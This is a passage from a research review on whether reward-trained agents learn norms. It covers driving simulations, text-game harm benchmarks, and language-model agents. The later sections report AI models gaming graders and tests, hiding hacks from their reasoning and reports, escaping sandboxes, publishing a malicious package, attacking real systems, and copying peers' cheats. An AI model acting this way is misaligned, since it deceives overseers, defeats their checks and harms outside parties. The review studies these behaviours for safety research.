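Gigaflow offers more direct evidence of why its agents stop at red lights. Each agent receives the weights of its own reward as an input, so researchers can change the weights without retraining the network. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reduced the weight on red lights, the same network became more likely to run them in pursuit of its other goals. It had learned how strongly to favor stopping under each set of weights, and had no separate tendency to stop.

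The Tartu agents' behavior depended on their penalty weights in a similar way. Cars with a weight below 0.1 on collisions were involved in 49% of the collisions between vehicles, although only about 19% of random pairs would include such a car. The weight on leaving the road affected how well cars avoided the edge only when it was below 0.25. This fits the decision rule, because once the expected penalty exceeds anything the agent could gain, increasing the penalty further has no effect.

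Designers can also write more of the norms into the reward. In *SHRED*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained cars, cyclists and pedestrians together by self-play but gave each type its own rewards. Pedestrians had incentives to use sidewalks and crosswalks and to wait at the kerb, and cars received double the usual collision penalty for hitting a pedestrian. On a benchmark that compares simulated traffic with recordings of real traffic, SHRED scored 0.631 for realism and Gigaflow 0.619. When all three types shared the same rewards and the same model of movement, the score fell to 0.604. Some of this drop may come from making pedestrians move like vehicles, so it does not measure the value of the norms alone.

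### Thirty minutes of human driving

Writing a reward for every norm is laborious, and Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded at a stop line. Agents can learn such conventions from recordings of human drivers without anyone having to define them. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play drivers may behave unpredictably around people, and keeps its agents' behavior close to that of a large model trained on human driving.

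Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, asked how little human data would be enough. Their reward was much closer to a pure task reward than those in Tartu or Gigaflow. An agent gained 1 for reaching its destination, lost 1 for a collision or leaving the road, and received nothing otherwise. Agents trained on short scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic. Each agent began where a recorded road user had been and headed for where that road user ended up, so the scenes conveyed some conventions, such as which side of the road to start on.

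Cornelisse and colleagues first trained a network, called the anchor, to predict what a human driver would do. They then froze it and trained a new agent by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the anchor's predictions. The training minimised

L = L_PPO + λ × the average of D_KL(τ ‖ π),

where L_PPO is the usual loss of the training algorithm, τ gives the anchor's probability for each action, and π gives the agent's. The average is over the situations that the agent itself meets, and λ was 0.075. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, here between the anchor's probabilities and the agent's:

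D_KL(τ ‖ π) = the sum, over all actions a, of τ(a) × log[ τ(a) / π(a) ].

Suppose that in some situation the anchor brakes with probability 0.8 and keeps going with probability 0.2. If the agent does the same, the divergence is zero. If it brakes half the time, the divergence is 0.19, and if it brakes only 5% of the time, it is 1.91. The penalty is therefore mild for an agent that is only less cautious than people, but severe for one that almost never does what people usually do. When two conventions earn the same task reward, even a mild penalty can determine which one the agent learns, as the extra penalty did for the simulated walkers.

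Cornelisse and colleagues tested the agents one at a time among replayed recordings of human traffic, in 10,000 scenes not used for training. A trip was successful if the agent reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road.

| Human driving data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Successful trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
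| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Adding thirty minutes of human driving data to self-play cut the agent's at-fault collisions by two-thirds. For comparison, a model that learned by imitation from 52 days of recordings had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6%. The anchor model trained on that half hour completed only 37% of its trips successfully by itself, so most of the agent's skill came from self-play. However, the agent left the road more often with the human data than without it, and its share of successful trips hardly changed.

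The crashes also became less severe. Without human data, 23.3% of at-fault collisions changed the car's velocity by more than 15 miles per hour, above which serious injury becomes much more likely. The best agents with human data reduced this to 2.0%. In videos, these agents kept larger gaps and were more likely to yield at intersections.

The agents trained with human data may have achieved much of this by driving more slowly. They took an average of 64 steps to finish a scene, compared with 38 for agents trained without it. A slower driver has more time to react and hits things less hard, even if it has learned nothing about who should go first. Cornelisse and colleagues could test whether the agents learned to yield or just slowed down by training an agent without human data but with a speed limit, then comparing how often it yields with how often the agents trained with human data do.

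### Replayed drivers and the question of fault

The replayed drivers follow their recorded paths whatever the agent does. They won't wave it through, drive into a gap it leaves or brake if it pulls out. The test therefore rewards an agent for fitting in with traffic that never makes room, but it can't show how the agent and a real driver would settle who goes first. It can also count a crash as the agent's fault when a human driver would have prevented it. For example, a recorded car may run into the back of an agent that has slowed down.

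Cornelisse and colleagues use an at-fault rate to exclude crashes in which the agent is hit from behind. It counts a collision only if the other vehicle was in front of the agent and the agent was moving towards it. This is a reasonable filter, but it differs from legal fault. A car that ignores a yield sign, pulls out and is hit from the side would not count as at fault, even though it broke the norm. Collisions not counted as the agent's fault rose from 0.6% without human data to 1.3% with 30 minutes of it, then fell back to 0.6% with 30 hours. Some of the increase may come from slower agents getting in the way of recorded cars.

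Cornelisse and colleagues also tested the agents among simple programmed cars, which, unlike replayed drivers, react by braking to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. They used the 200 scenes with the most interaction and ran each agent ten times per scene. Thirty minutes of human data reduced the at-fault rate from 4.9% to 2.6% among replayed drivers, but only from 3.8% to 2.8% among the programmed cars. The smaller improvement is less than two standard errors, and the standard error understates the uncertainty because each scene was run repeatedly. The programmed cars are not a substitute for people either, since they respond to the distance ahead and not to who has priority.

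The variety of training scenes made a larger difference than the human data in these tests. Among replayed drivers, agents trained without human data had an at-fault rate of 46.2% after practising in 10 scenes and 4.9% after practising in 50,000. Such practice teaches agents to avoid other vehicles, but it could not teach these agents to obey traffic lights or stop signs, which their inputs left out. The inputs described lanes, road lines, road edges and nearby road users.

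To test whether human data teaches priority, researchers would need to add the signs and lights to these inputs and repeat the stop-line scenarios from Tartu. If the agent had learned the norm from people, the car on the side road would usually give way, but less often when the line was hidden.

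## Norm violations by reward-trained agents in text games

Sisask and colleagues found no general way to compute whether a car had yielded, and compliance with many other norms is at least as hard to compute. Text games avoid this problem because people can label the violations in advance. The player reads a description of a scene, types or picks an action, and reads the next scene. An author has written every scene, so annotators can mark which actions involve stealing, deception or killing. Researchers can then train an agent on the game's points alone and count the marked actions it takes.

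The labels are based on ordinary moral norms from outside the game. In the MACHIAVELLI games, discussed below, killing another character always counts as a violation, even in self-defence. The number of violations therefore can't show whether an agent follows the rules the characters expect of one another.

### Jiminy Cricket

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) labelled immoral actions in 25 adventure games that Infocom made in the 1980s. A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and rated each harmful action from 1 to 3, with murder rated 3, theft 2 and attempted theft 1. An action counted as immoral if there was something bad about it, even if other considerations might justify it.

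The games' points match these labels poorly. One game awards points for killing a lizard gruesomely. In others, players earn no points for helping an old man and lose none for blowing pepper in a butler's face. When human experts played through the games, 17.2% of the actions that earned them points were immoral.

The agent in the study used GPT-2, an early language model, to suggest commands, and Q-learning to choose among them. Hendrycks and colleagues compared it with a version that added a model of commonsense morality, a second language model trained on everyday moral judgements. Whenever this model scored a command as immoral, they subtracted 10 from its Q value, which in effect banned the command. Another version applied the same ban using the true labels instead of the model's scores.

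| Player | Immorality per episode | Share of available points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Random agent | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| Agent trained on points | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Same, with the morality model | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Same, with the true labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

The morality model reduced immorality by 39% with almost no loss of points. (The paper's text gives 64%, which doesn't match its table.) With the true labels, nearly all the harm disappeared and the agent kept 96% of its score, so most of the harm it had done without the ban had earned it no points. In the game *Starcross*, the agent trained on points had its highest immorality score, 10.76, and finished with slightly fewer points than it started with. The agent seems indifferent to harm that brings neither a gain nor a penalty.

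These agents earned only a small share of the points, so they may have met few situations where harm earns points. The human experts took few unnecessary immoral actions and still had a harm score of 14.12 by the end of a game, which suggests that some harm is needed to win. But progress and harm don't always rise together. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested language-model agents on the same games with the same labels. With the games' official hints, GPT-5's progress rose from 38% to 70% and its harm score rose from 17.2 to 21.8. OpenAI's o3 progressed from 31% to 60%, while its harm score fell from 18.7 to 17.2.

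Hendrycks and colleagues also tried subtracting 0.5 from the agent's reward for every immoral action instead of banning such actions. Even with the true labels, immorality fell only to 1.26, compared with 0.13 under the ban. The points an action earns can outweigh the penalty. The agent also has to incur the penalty before learning about it, whereas the ban applies before the agent acts.

### The MACHIAVELLI games

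In Jiminy Cricket, the agent trained on points did only 14% more harm than the random one. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text games in which the player picks each action from a list. The benchmark's labels cover thirteen kinds of ethical violation, four kinds of power, and "disutility", which counts the scenes where the player's action reduces other characters' welfare. Mujtaba and colleagues used ten of the games and the most frequent kinds of violation. They describe the labels as the combined judgements of experts, but *porting machiavelli to inspect*, an account of re-implementing the benchmark, states that a language model wrote the labels and that people's labels served as a check.

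Mujtaba and colleagues trained a separate Q-learning agent on each game's points for 50,000 steps. The table shows points as a share of the total available in each game, and the other scores on a scale where an agent choosing actions at random gets 100.

| Agent | Points | Violations | Harm to others' welfare | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on points | 29.7 | 162 | 177 | 164 |
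| Trained on points, with a penalty for predicted harm | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Trained on points, then adjusted (α = 0.5) | 15.6 | 100 | 102 | 96 |
| Trained on points, then adjusted (α = 1) | 11.9 | 95 | 96 | 88 |

The third agent, which works much like the Jiminy Cricket agent with the morality model, kept 89% of the points agent's advantage over random play and removed 91% of the points agent's excess violations. As in Jiminy Cricket, the agent trained only on points did much more harm than its score required.

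Some of the excess could come from longer games, because the scores are totals for a whole playthrough and an agent that survives longer has more chances to do harm. Phan and colleagues recommend dividing such totals by the number of steps when episodes differ in length. The points agent scored 30% to 97% higher than the random one on all fifteen measures of harm and power, as expected if it played longer. But the agent with the penalty earned nearly as many points with few excess violations, so longer games are unlikely to explain all of the excess.

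### Adjusting a trained agent's choices

The last two rows of the table show the method that Mujtaba and colleagues proposed. It leaves the trained agent unchanged and adjusts its choices as it plays. They trained a classifier for each kind of harm on other MACHIAVELLI games. In a new scene, the classifier gives each available action a score C(a), which is higher the more likely the action is to involve that harm. The method turns these scores into probabilities that favour harmless actions:

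P_attribute(a) = exp(−C(a)) / the sum of exp(−C) over all available actions.

It turns the agent's Q values into probabilities P_RL(a) in the same way, but without the minus sign, and then mixes the two:

π(a) = (1 − α) × P_RL(a) + α × P_attribute(a).

The weight α ranges from 0, where the agent alone chooses the action, to 1, where the classifier alone does. In one scene from the games, the player can either snap a wounded man's neck or take his supplies and leave him alive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent's Q values are 2 for killing him and 1 for leaving him alive, and that the killing classifier scores these actions at 3 and −2. The probability of killing him is then 0.73 at α = 0, 0.37 at α = 0.5, and 0.007 at α = 1.

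This is still high even though the classifier is almost certain which action is the killing, because averaging can't reduce an action's probability by more than the fraction α. Multiplying the two sets of probabilities and rescaling the results would reduce it to about 0.02. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a multiplicative rule of this kind to make a frozen agent's decisions fairer to several parties, but does not apply it to norm violations.

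At α = 0.5, the adjusted agent's violations fell from 162 to about 100, but it lost 80% of its advantage in points over an agent that picks actions at random. Both totals were close to the random agent's. Mixing in random choices might have had a similar effect, so a useful control would replace the classifier's probabilities with equal probabilities for every action.

The scores for individual harms are better evidence than the totals that the classifiers work, because each adjusted agent was steered away from only one kind of harm and the totals include all the others. At α = 0.5, agents scored 79 for deception and 75 for intending harm when steered away from those harms, well below the random level, but the agent steered away from killing still scored 101 for it. At α = 1, the scores fell to 65 for deception, 47 for intending harm and 50 for killing.

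Penalising predicted harm during training preserved more points than adjusting the agent's choices afterwards. The extended version of *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* reports a violation score of 106 for both the penalised agent and the adjusted agent at α = 0.2, but the penalised agent earned 27.7 points and the adjusted agent 19.2. The penalised agent could practise finding less harmful routes to the points. The adjusted agent had learned the game without the penalty, and each change to its choices may have taken it into scenes it knew less well. However, adjustment lets designers choose which harm to reduce, and by how much, without retraining the agent.

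False alarms probably lower the agent's score too. The classifiers caught about 90% of harmful actions on average, but their reported scores imply that only about 11% of the actions they flagged as killing, and 6% of those they flagged as stealing, actually were. Each false alarm pushes the agent away from a harmless action that may be useful. Mujtaba and colleagues accept the false alarms because they consider missed violations worse. The agent can't learn to exploit the classifiers' mistakes, though, because it is no longer training.

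The method also works in reverse. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered the agent trained with the penalty towards killing, its killing score rose from 102 to 163 at α = 0.8. The restraint depends on the direction and strength that people choose for the adjustment, and the agent does not need to have learned anything about the norm.

### Games chosen because harm pays

The largest objection to the score of 162 is that the games were not chosen at random. MACHIAVELLI's 30 test games were selected from its 134 because agents trained to maximise reward did badly on the measures of behaviour in them, which means they are games where points and harm go together. Mujtaba and colleagues then chose ten of these 30, mainly to cover the different kinds of violation.

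This kind of selection can produce a high average by itself. Suppose that agents trained on points averaged exactly 100 over all 134 games, no worse than random, and that their scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50. The 30 games with the highest scores would then average about 167. The real selection was less direct than taking the highest scores. The true average over all the games may well be above 100, but we can't determine it from the ten games.

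Choosing games that link points to harm makes sense for testing a way to reduce harm, but it makes the scores a poor estimate of how reward-trained agents behave in general. Jiminy Cricket's games were not chosen for this link, which may be one reason its agent exceeded the random level by only 14%. The comparison is rough because the agents and labels differ and the Jiminy Cricket agents made little progress.

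Results vary greatly even among the ten selected games. The extended version of *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* gives the agent trained on points an average score of 177 for harm to others' welfare, with a standard deviation of 152 between games. The standard error is therefore 48, which puts the average only 1.6 standard errors above the random agent's score of 100. For trespassing, the average is 197 and the standard deviation is 325. If every game had scored at least 100, the standard deviation could not have exceeded 308, even with the whole excess in a single game, so the agent trained on points must have trespassed less than the random agent in at least one game.

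The results show that training an agent to score points can make it do more harm than choosing actions at random would. They don't establish how often this happens, because that depends on how often harm earns points, which the choice of games largely determined. Real tasks may reward harm more or less often than these games do, and people outside a game can respond in ways that no game's author anticipated.

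### Whether the agents represent norms

An agent could have a high violation count whether or not it knows the norms it breaks. The MACHIAVELLI agents process each action with DeBERTa, a language model trained on a large body of human writing before it was used in any game. DeBERTa probably already distinguished descriptions of theft from descriptions of shopping. If a probe found this distinction in the agent, it might have come entirely from that earlier training.

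The game gives the agent little reason to add to this knowledge. Characters object to a theft only if the game's author wrote an objection, and the objection affects the agent only if it changes the points that follow. Because the script is fixed and the agent plays the same game hundreds of times, it can learn which thefts have bad consequences without learning that theft is wrong, or even what the thefts have in common.

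An agent of this type may not need to understand the text. Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021), in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, trained the same basic kind of agent on 12 text games, but replaced every description and action with a fixed list of random numbers. Two sentences that differed by one word became unrelated lists, so the agent could recognise a repeated sentence but had no information about its meaning. These agents earned 25% of the available points on average, compared with 21% for agents that read the text, and did worse than those agents in only one game. An agent can evidently score well by memorising which actions lead to points, even if it can't tell killing from opening a door.

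Pretrained knowledge of word meanings helps agents more when a game uses unfamiliar vocabulary. Gruppi, Murugesan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effects of Fine-tuning Language Models for Text-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents on household tidying games. With familiar vocabulary, agents that read through a frozen, pretrained language network scored 0.66 or 0.70, depending on the network, and agents given random numbers instead scored 0.58. With new vocabulary, the agents with a pretrained network scored 0.65 or 0.53, and those given random numbers scored 0.15. When the researchers also trained the language network on the game's reward, the agents did worse and the network lost some of its information about words. In the game *Zork I*, its representation of "bloody axe" moved towards that of "kitchen", because the two occur together in a rewarded part of the game.

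Training on a task might therefore weaken an agent's knowledge of norms. A network that at first associates a bloody axe with violence might come to associate it mainly with the place where the agent earns points. Gruppi and colleagues did not test words for harm or wrongdoing, so this remains a guess.

Understanding language does not by itself produce restraint either. Mujtaba and colleagues also tested LLaMA 2, a language model with no training on the games. It scored 104 on violations, and 97 when its instructions included an ethical statement, both close to a random agent's score. The re-run in *porting machiavelli to inspect* found that Claude models from about mid-2026 were often no better than random on the 30 test games. It used one run per game and gave the models only the current scene.

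As of December 2026, nobody appears to have probed a reward-trained text-game agent for norms or for what the characters want. In the nearest attempt, Yao and colleagues used plots to compare their agents' internal representations of scenes from *Zork I*. The agent that read the text separated scenes it had seen in training from new ones, regardless of their meaning. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) did train linear probes to distinguish sentences about six moral themes, such as harm and fairness, from matched neutral sentences, but the language models it probed had not learned to play a game for points.

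Text games would suit such a study because the labels already exist. Researchers could train a probe to detect theft from an agent's activations, once before the agent learned a game and once after, and test both versions on thefts with different wording. Higher accuracy after training would suggest that playing for points had taught the agent something about theft. If accuracy fell, that would suggest the agent had lost some of the information about theft that its language network already encoded.

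An agent trained on random numbers would be a cleaner test, since its inputs contain no information about theft. If a probe could still pick out thefts that were not in the probe's training data, the agent must have learned to group thefts by their consequences in the game. By the argument about relevance to reward, this would happen only in games where thefts share consequences that affect the points.

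## Whether language-model agents follow the norms they can state

A text-game agent built on a language model may know what theft is before it has scored any points, so its conduct shows only what it does with that knowledge. The same applies to the most capable agents in use today, which are language models that write code, run programs and search the web. Developers first train such a model to predict huge amounts of human writing, much of which is about what people want and object to. They usually then train it on people's judgements of its answers, and also reward it for success at tasks, such as writing code that passes tests.

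Language-model agents are a good test of whether an agent that knows a norm will follow it. If a model can state a norm but violates it, knowing the norm was not enough to make it comply. Compliance is harder to interpret, because it may come from the rewards developers also give models for following rules. These agents can't show whether task reward alone would teach a network what people want, because they have learned that from other sources.

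### What models learn from text and feedback

Even fairly old models had a readable representation of human wellbeing. Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, used pairs of short scenarios, such as buying a toothbrush with soft bristles and buying one that hurts the gums. They took the lists of numbers that a language model produced for these pairs and found the single direction along which the lists varied most. They used human labels only to decide which end of this direction was pleasant. With an OpenAI model, the direction identified the more pleasant scenario in 73.7% of pairs, against 50% for guessing. An older model, BERT-large, scored 74.6% after training on the whole labelled dataset.

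The 73.7% was the best result from 14 models and several ways of wording the input. The scenarios also concern how pleasant something is for one person, which is not a norm, and words in them such as "hurt" reveal much of the answer.

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, trained small models to write positive film reviews, rewarding each review with the sum of human ratings of its words. They then trained probes to estimate this feedback from the models' activations. The features that the probes relied on were similar to those that GPT-4 independently identified as relevant to the training. A model trained only on text would already distinguish "great" from "awful", so attributing these features to the feedback requires comparing each model with its version from before the feedback.

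Marks and colleagues also trained some models on data that marked the more toxic answer as preferred. A probe that recovers the feedback from such a model recovers a preference for toxicity, so a successful probe does not show that the model has learned what people generally want.

### Cheating that the model disowns

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) provides the clearest early evidence that models break rules they understand. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gave models tasks in software development and AI research. In one task, it asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The code o3 wrote searched the scoring system's memory for the correct answer and returned it, after disabling the mechanism that would have measured the code's true running time.

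METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. With only ten trials, the true rate of "no" answers could be as low as about 74%. But on some other tasks o3 reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted, so it was not simply agreeing with the suspicion implied by the question. The driving agent that went round the stop line in Tartu may have had no representation of a rule against doing so, but that doesn't explain o3's behavior.

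How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the tasks. In HCAST, a broad set of mostly software tasks, METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it found cheating in about 30% of runs, more than 43 times the HCAST rate, and on one task o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests this is because o3 could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench, although those tasks may also have been harder. METR thinks it may have missed some cases.

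METR ran o3 on one task 20 times with each of several added instructions. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack had almost no effect, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt described the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. The standard error at that 70% rate is 10 percentage points, so METR could have missed a modest improvement.

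People working on METR's tasks earned money for high scores, yet METR knew of only one case of a person cheating the way the models did. It adds that people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

The models received no reward for their scores in these tests. METR attributes the cheating to a habit that had earned reward in training and carried over to similar tasks. So training favoured behaviour that fits the decision rule described earlier, that an agent acts when the gain exceeds the expected sanction, but o3 did not have to make that calculation during the test.

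### What the network represents during a violation

METR asked its question after o3 had already written the plan, so the answer doesn't establish that the network represented the user's wishes while it was cheating. Anthropic's 2026 system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's safety and abilities, describes two tools the company used to look inside a network during violations. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations down into many features, each active on only a few kinds of text. An activation verbalizer turns activations into short descriptions in words.

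In one training episode, a model was told to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted the file containing that test, reasoning that "removing a file is different" from modifying one. It then reported that all five tests passed and did not mention the deletion. During the deletion, a feature related to self-aware rule-breaking and features associated with illegal or harmful acts were active. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to worry about a penalty for deleting tests.

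In another episode, the model was told not to use macros. It used them anyway and added an unused variable indicating that it had not. The verbalizer described this as a trick to mislead automated checks, although the model's written output did not mention any grader.

This is better evidence than o3's answers were that a model can represent an action as a violation while taking it. But Anthropic did not test whether the model's apparent reasoning about graders affected what it did, and these were case studies of behavior it calls rare. The two tools also gave different results for the deletion. The verbalizer found reasoning about a grader in about a tenth of the text, while the autoencoder had no feature for it, which Anthropic suspects is because the autoencoder was too small. In the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports more generally that its analyses indicate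 the model is aware that reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them.

In an early version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic suppressed activation directions associated with being tested, being monitored, or behaving differently when unobserved. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more often with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception and power-seeking changed little. Suppressing unrelated directions had smaller or statistically insignificant effects. Some of the model's good conduct therefore seems to depend on an internal representation of being tested or watched.

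A model's written reasoning is easier to examine than its activations, but training can make it less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes Google's approach to that model's safety. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the model's safety card on a small experimental run in which training put pressure on the written reasoning. During the run, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

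If these signs fairly measure the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while those it discussed openly fell only from 89 to 80. An observer who relied on the vocabulary would have concluded that the model was learning to obey the rule. In a comparable run without the pressure on written reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

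### Deciding that the norm does not apply

A model may also break a norm after reasoning that the situation is an exception. In a 2026 assessment, Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the environment as a simulation. Anthropic showed the same evidence, piece by piece, to fresh copies of the model that had no exercise to complete, and these copies were much more likely to recognise that the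 system was real. This suggests that pursuing the task had biased the model's interpretation.

Anthropic also reran the model from points within the incident after editing the evidence. When the edits made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found weak evidence in the model's activations that it was sometimes less sure that it was in a simulation than it claimed.

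Claude Fable 5 had described price-fixing as unethical, but it justified it while running a simulated business. A model like this would pass a questionnaire about norms and still break them whenever it found a reason to treat the case as an exception.

Incidents this severe were rare. The four came from seven runs, and Anthropic found no others as bad when it searched about 481 million transcripts. But that total is weak evidence of how often a model would do this when it had the chance, because most of those transcripts presumably offered no comparable opportunity.

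### Changing the reward while the knowledge stays

None of these cases isolates the effect of task reward, because the models had been through many kinds of training. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They used reinforcement learning to train a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's training environments that they knew allowed cheating. They call the resulting model Hacker-Opus.

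Hacker-Opus learned to cheat, and its misconduct went well beyond the cheats it had practised. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to obtain an answer key. In one simulation, it found notes by an earlier agent that had considered an attack but stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus checked that the target appeared to be real, then carried out an attack anyway. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

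The extra training probably did not remove the model's knowledge that such attacks are wrong, since the notes it had just read contained the ethical objection and it went on to attack systems it had described as real. The kind of behaviour that earned reward had changed. The model appeared aligned in tests that had no obvious grader or no way to gain reward by misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it sought to preserve itself or to gain reward beyond the current task.

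The experiment was deliberately extreme, because developers normally try to find and repair environments that reward cheating. Qi and colleagues consider it a plausible stand-in for a real training run in which developers don't make that effort. Earlier work also suggests that cheating learned in training can spread to unrelated tasks. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, among others, as evidence of this.

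OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. OpenAI notes that versions of several leading models saved during training reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward, without special prompting. In the terms used for the apple agent, such a model has learned the preferences of whoever controls its reward. If the grader checks only the test results, those preferences can differ from the user's.

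### When a teammate's cheat is accepted

Vaid's own experiments varied only what the agents saw of one another's work, keeping the training and the rule the same. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. In every condition, Vaid instructed the agents not to change the tests or write code that singled out particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents in total, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

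Of the agents working alone, 7% broke the rule. Other agents could open a record of their teammates' code, in which code that had passed the visible tests was labelled "accepted". The table shows how often three models cheated, by the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
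| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's 44% cheating rate with no cheats in view is probably due to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated when they worked alone and their instructions included this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 agents that worked in teams with an empty record and without the sentence.

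An accepted cheat could have this effect by showing agents what the system permits or how to cheat. The sentence about acceptance contained no code, so a demonstration wasn't necessary. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that then saw one in the record still cheated, so permission wasn't necessary either. However, copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid changed only the label, adding a note that an audit had later overturned the decision to accept the cheat.

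These agents quickly learned the norm their group seemed to enforce, which contradicted the one in their instructions. Vaid points out that people, too, are more likely to break a rule after seeing others break it with approval. For a model that spent much of its training earning reward for passing tests, "accepted" may also be a strong cue for what used to earn reward.

Vaid also looked for a representation of permission in the activations of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. Vaid trained a probe to detect statements that cheating was allowed, and scaled its scores so that 0 was the average for agents working alone and 1 was the average for agents told that cheating was permitted. Agents that saw a cheat labeled as accepted scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. If the two groups are treated as independent, the difference is about 1.6 standard errors,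 so the probe is weak evidence that the model represents the label itself as permission. Vaid did not edit the activations to find out whether they affected the cheating.

The influence mostly stayed within a conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on the next, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Cheating also spread from neighbour to neighbour in networks of 256 agents, but on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

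Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat, so its true rate of cheating in this setting is probably below 4%. It had the same instructions and example to copy as the other models, so differences in training are a likely reason it behaved differently. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another team found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

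### Whether the tasks were ambiguous

Some apparent violations may be misunderstandings. In one of METR's tasks, o3 often tried to read an answer file that did not exist. METR counted this as reward hacking but acknowledged that it wasn't clearly cheating. In another task, the instructions allowed only a few programming operations, but models often used others, perhaps because they had forgotten the restriction.

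*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, gives a neater example. One problem asks for any pair of numbers that meets a condition. For one input, a vast number of pairs meet it, but the test accepts only one. A program that returns that pair for that input gives a correct answer but also singles out a test input. *EvilGenie* reports such problems separately because it is debatable what a model should do with them.

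The cybersecurity exercises were also ambiguous because none of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target.

If ambiguity were the whole explanation, clearer information should remove the violations. Several of the studies tried this.

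| Model | What the researchers made clearer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | The model should not cheat | Almost no change |
| GPT-4.1 | The test is known to be faulty | Cheating fell from 86% to 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | The test is known to be faulty | Cheating fell from 61% to 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | The test is known to be faulty | Cheating fell from 95% to 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Nobody had authorised the attack | Attacks became much less frequent |
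| Claude Mythos 5 | The environment was probably real | Little change in actions |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The environment was certainly real | The model stood down |

Ambiguity explains much of some models' violations but little of others'. Opus 4.7 seems to have misunderstood what it was allowed to do, and correcting the mistake helped. o3 had little misunderstanding to correct, since it could already state that its plan was not what the user intended. Mythos 5 falls in between, because it treated any remaining doubt as a reason to continue. Instructions nearly always leave some doubt, so an agent that complies only when there is none will be unreliable.

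### Better instructions, training and models

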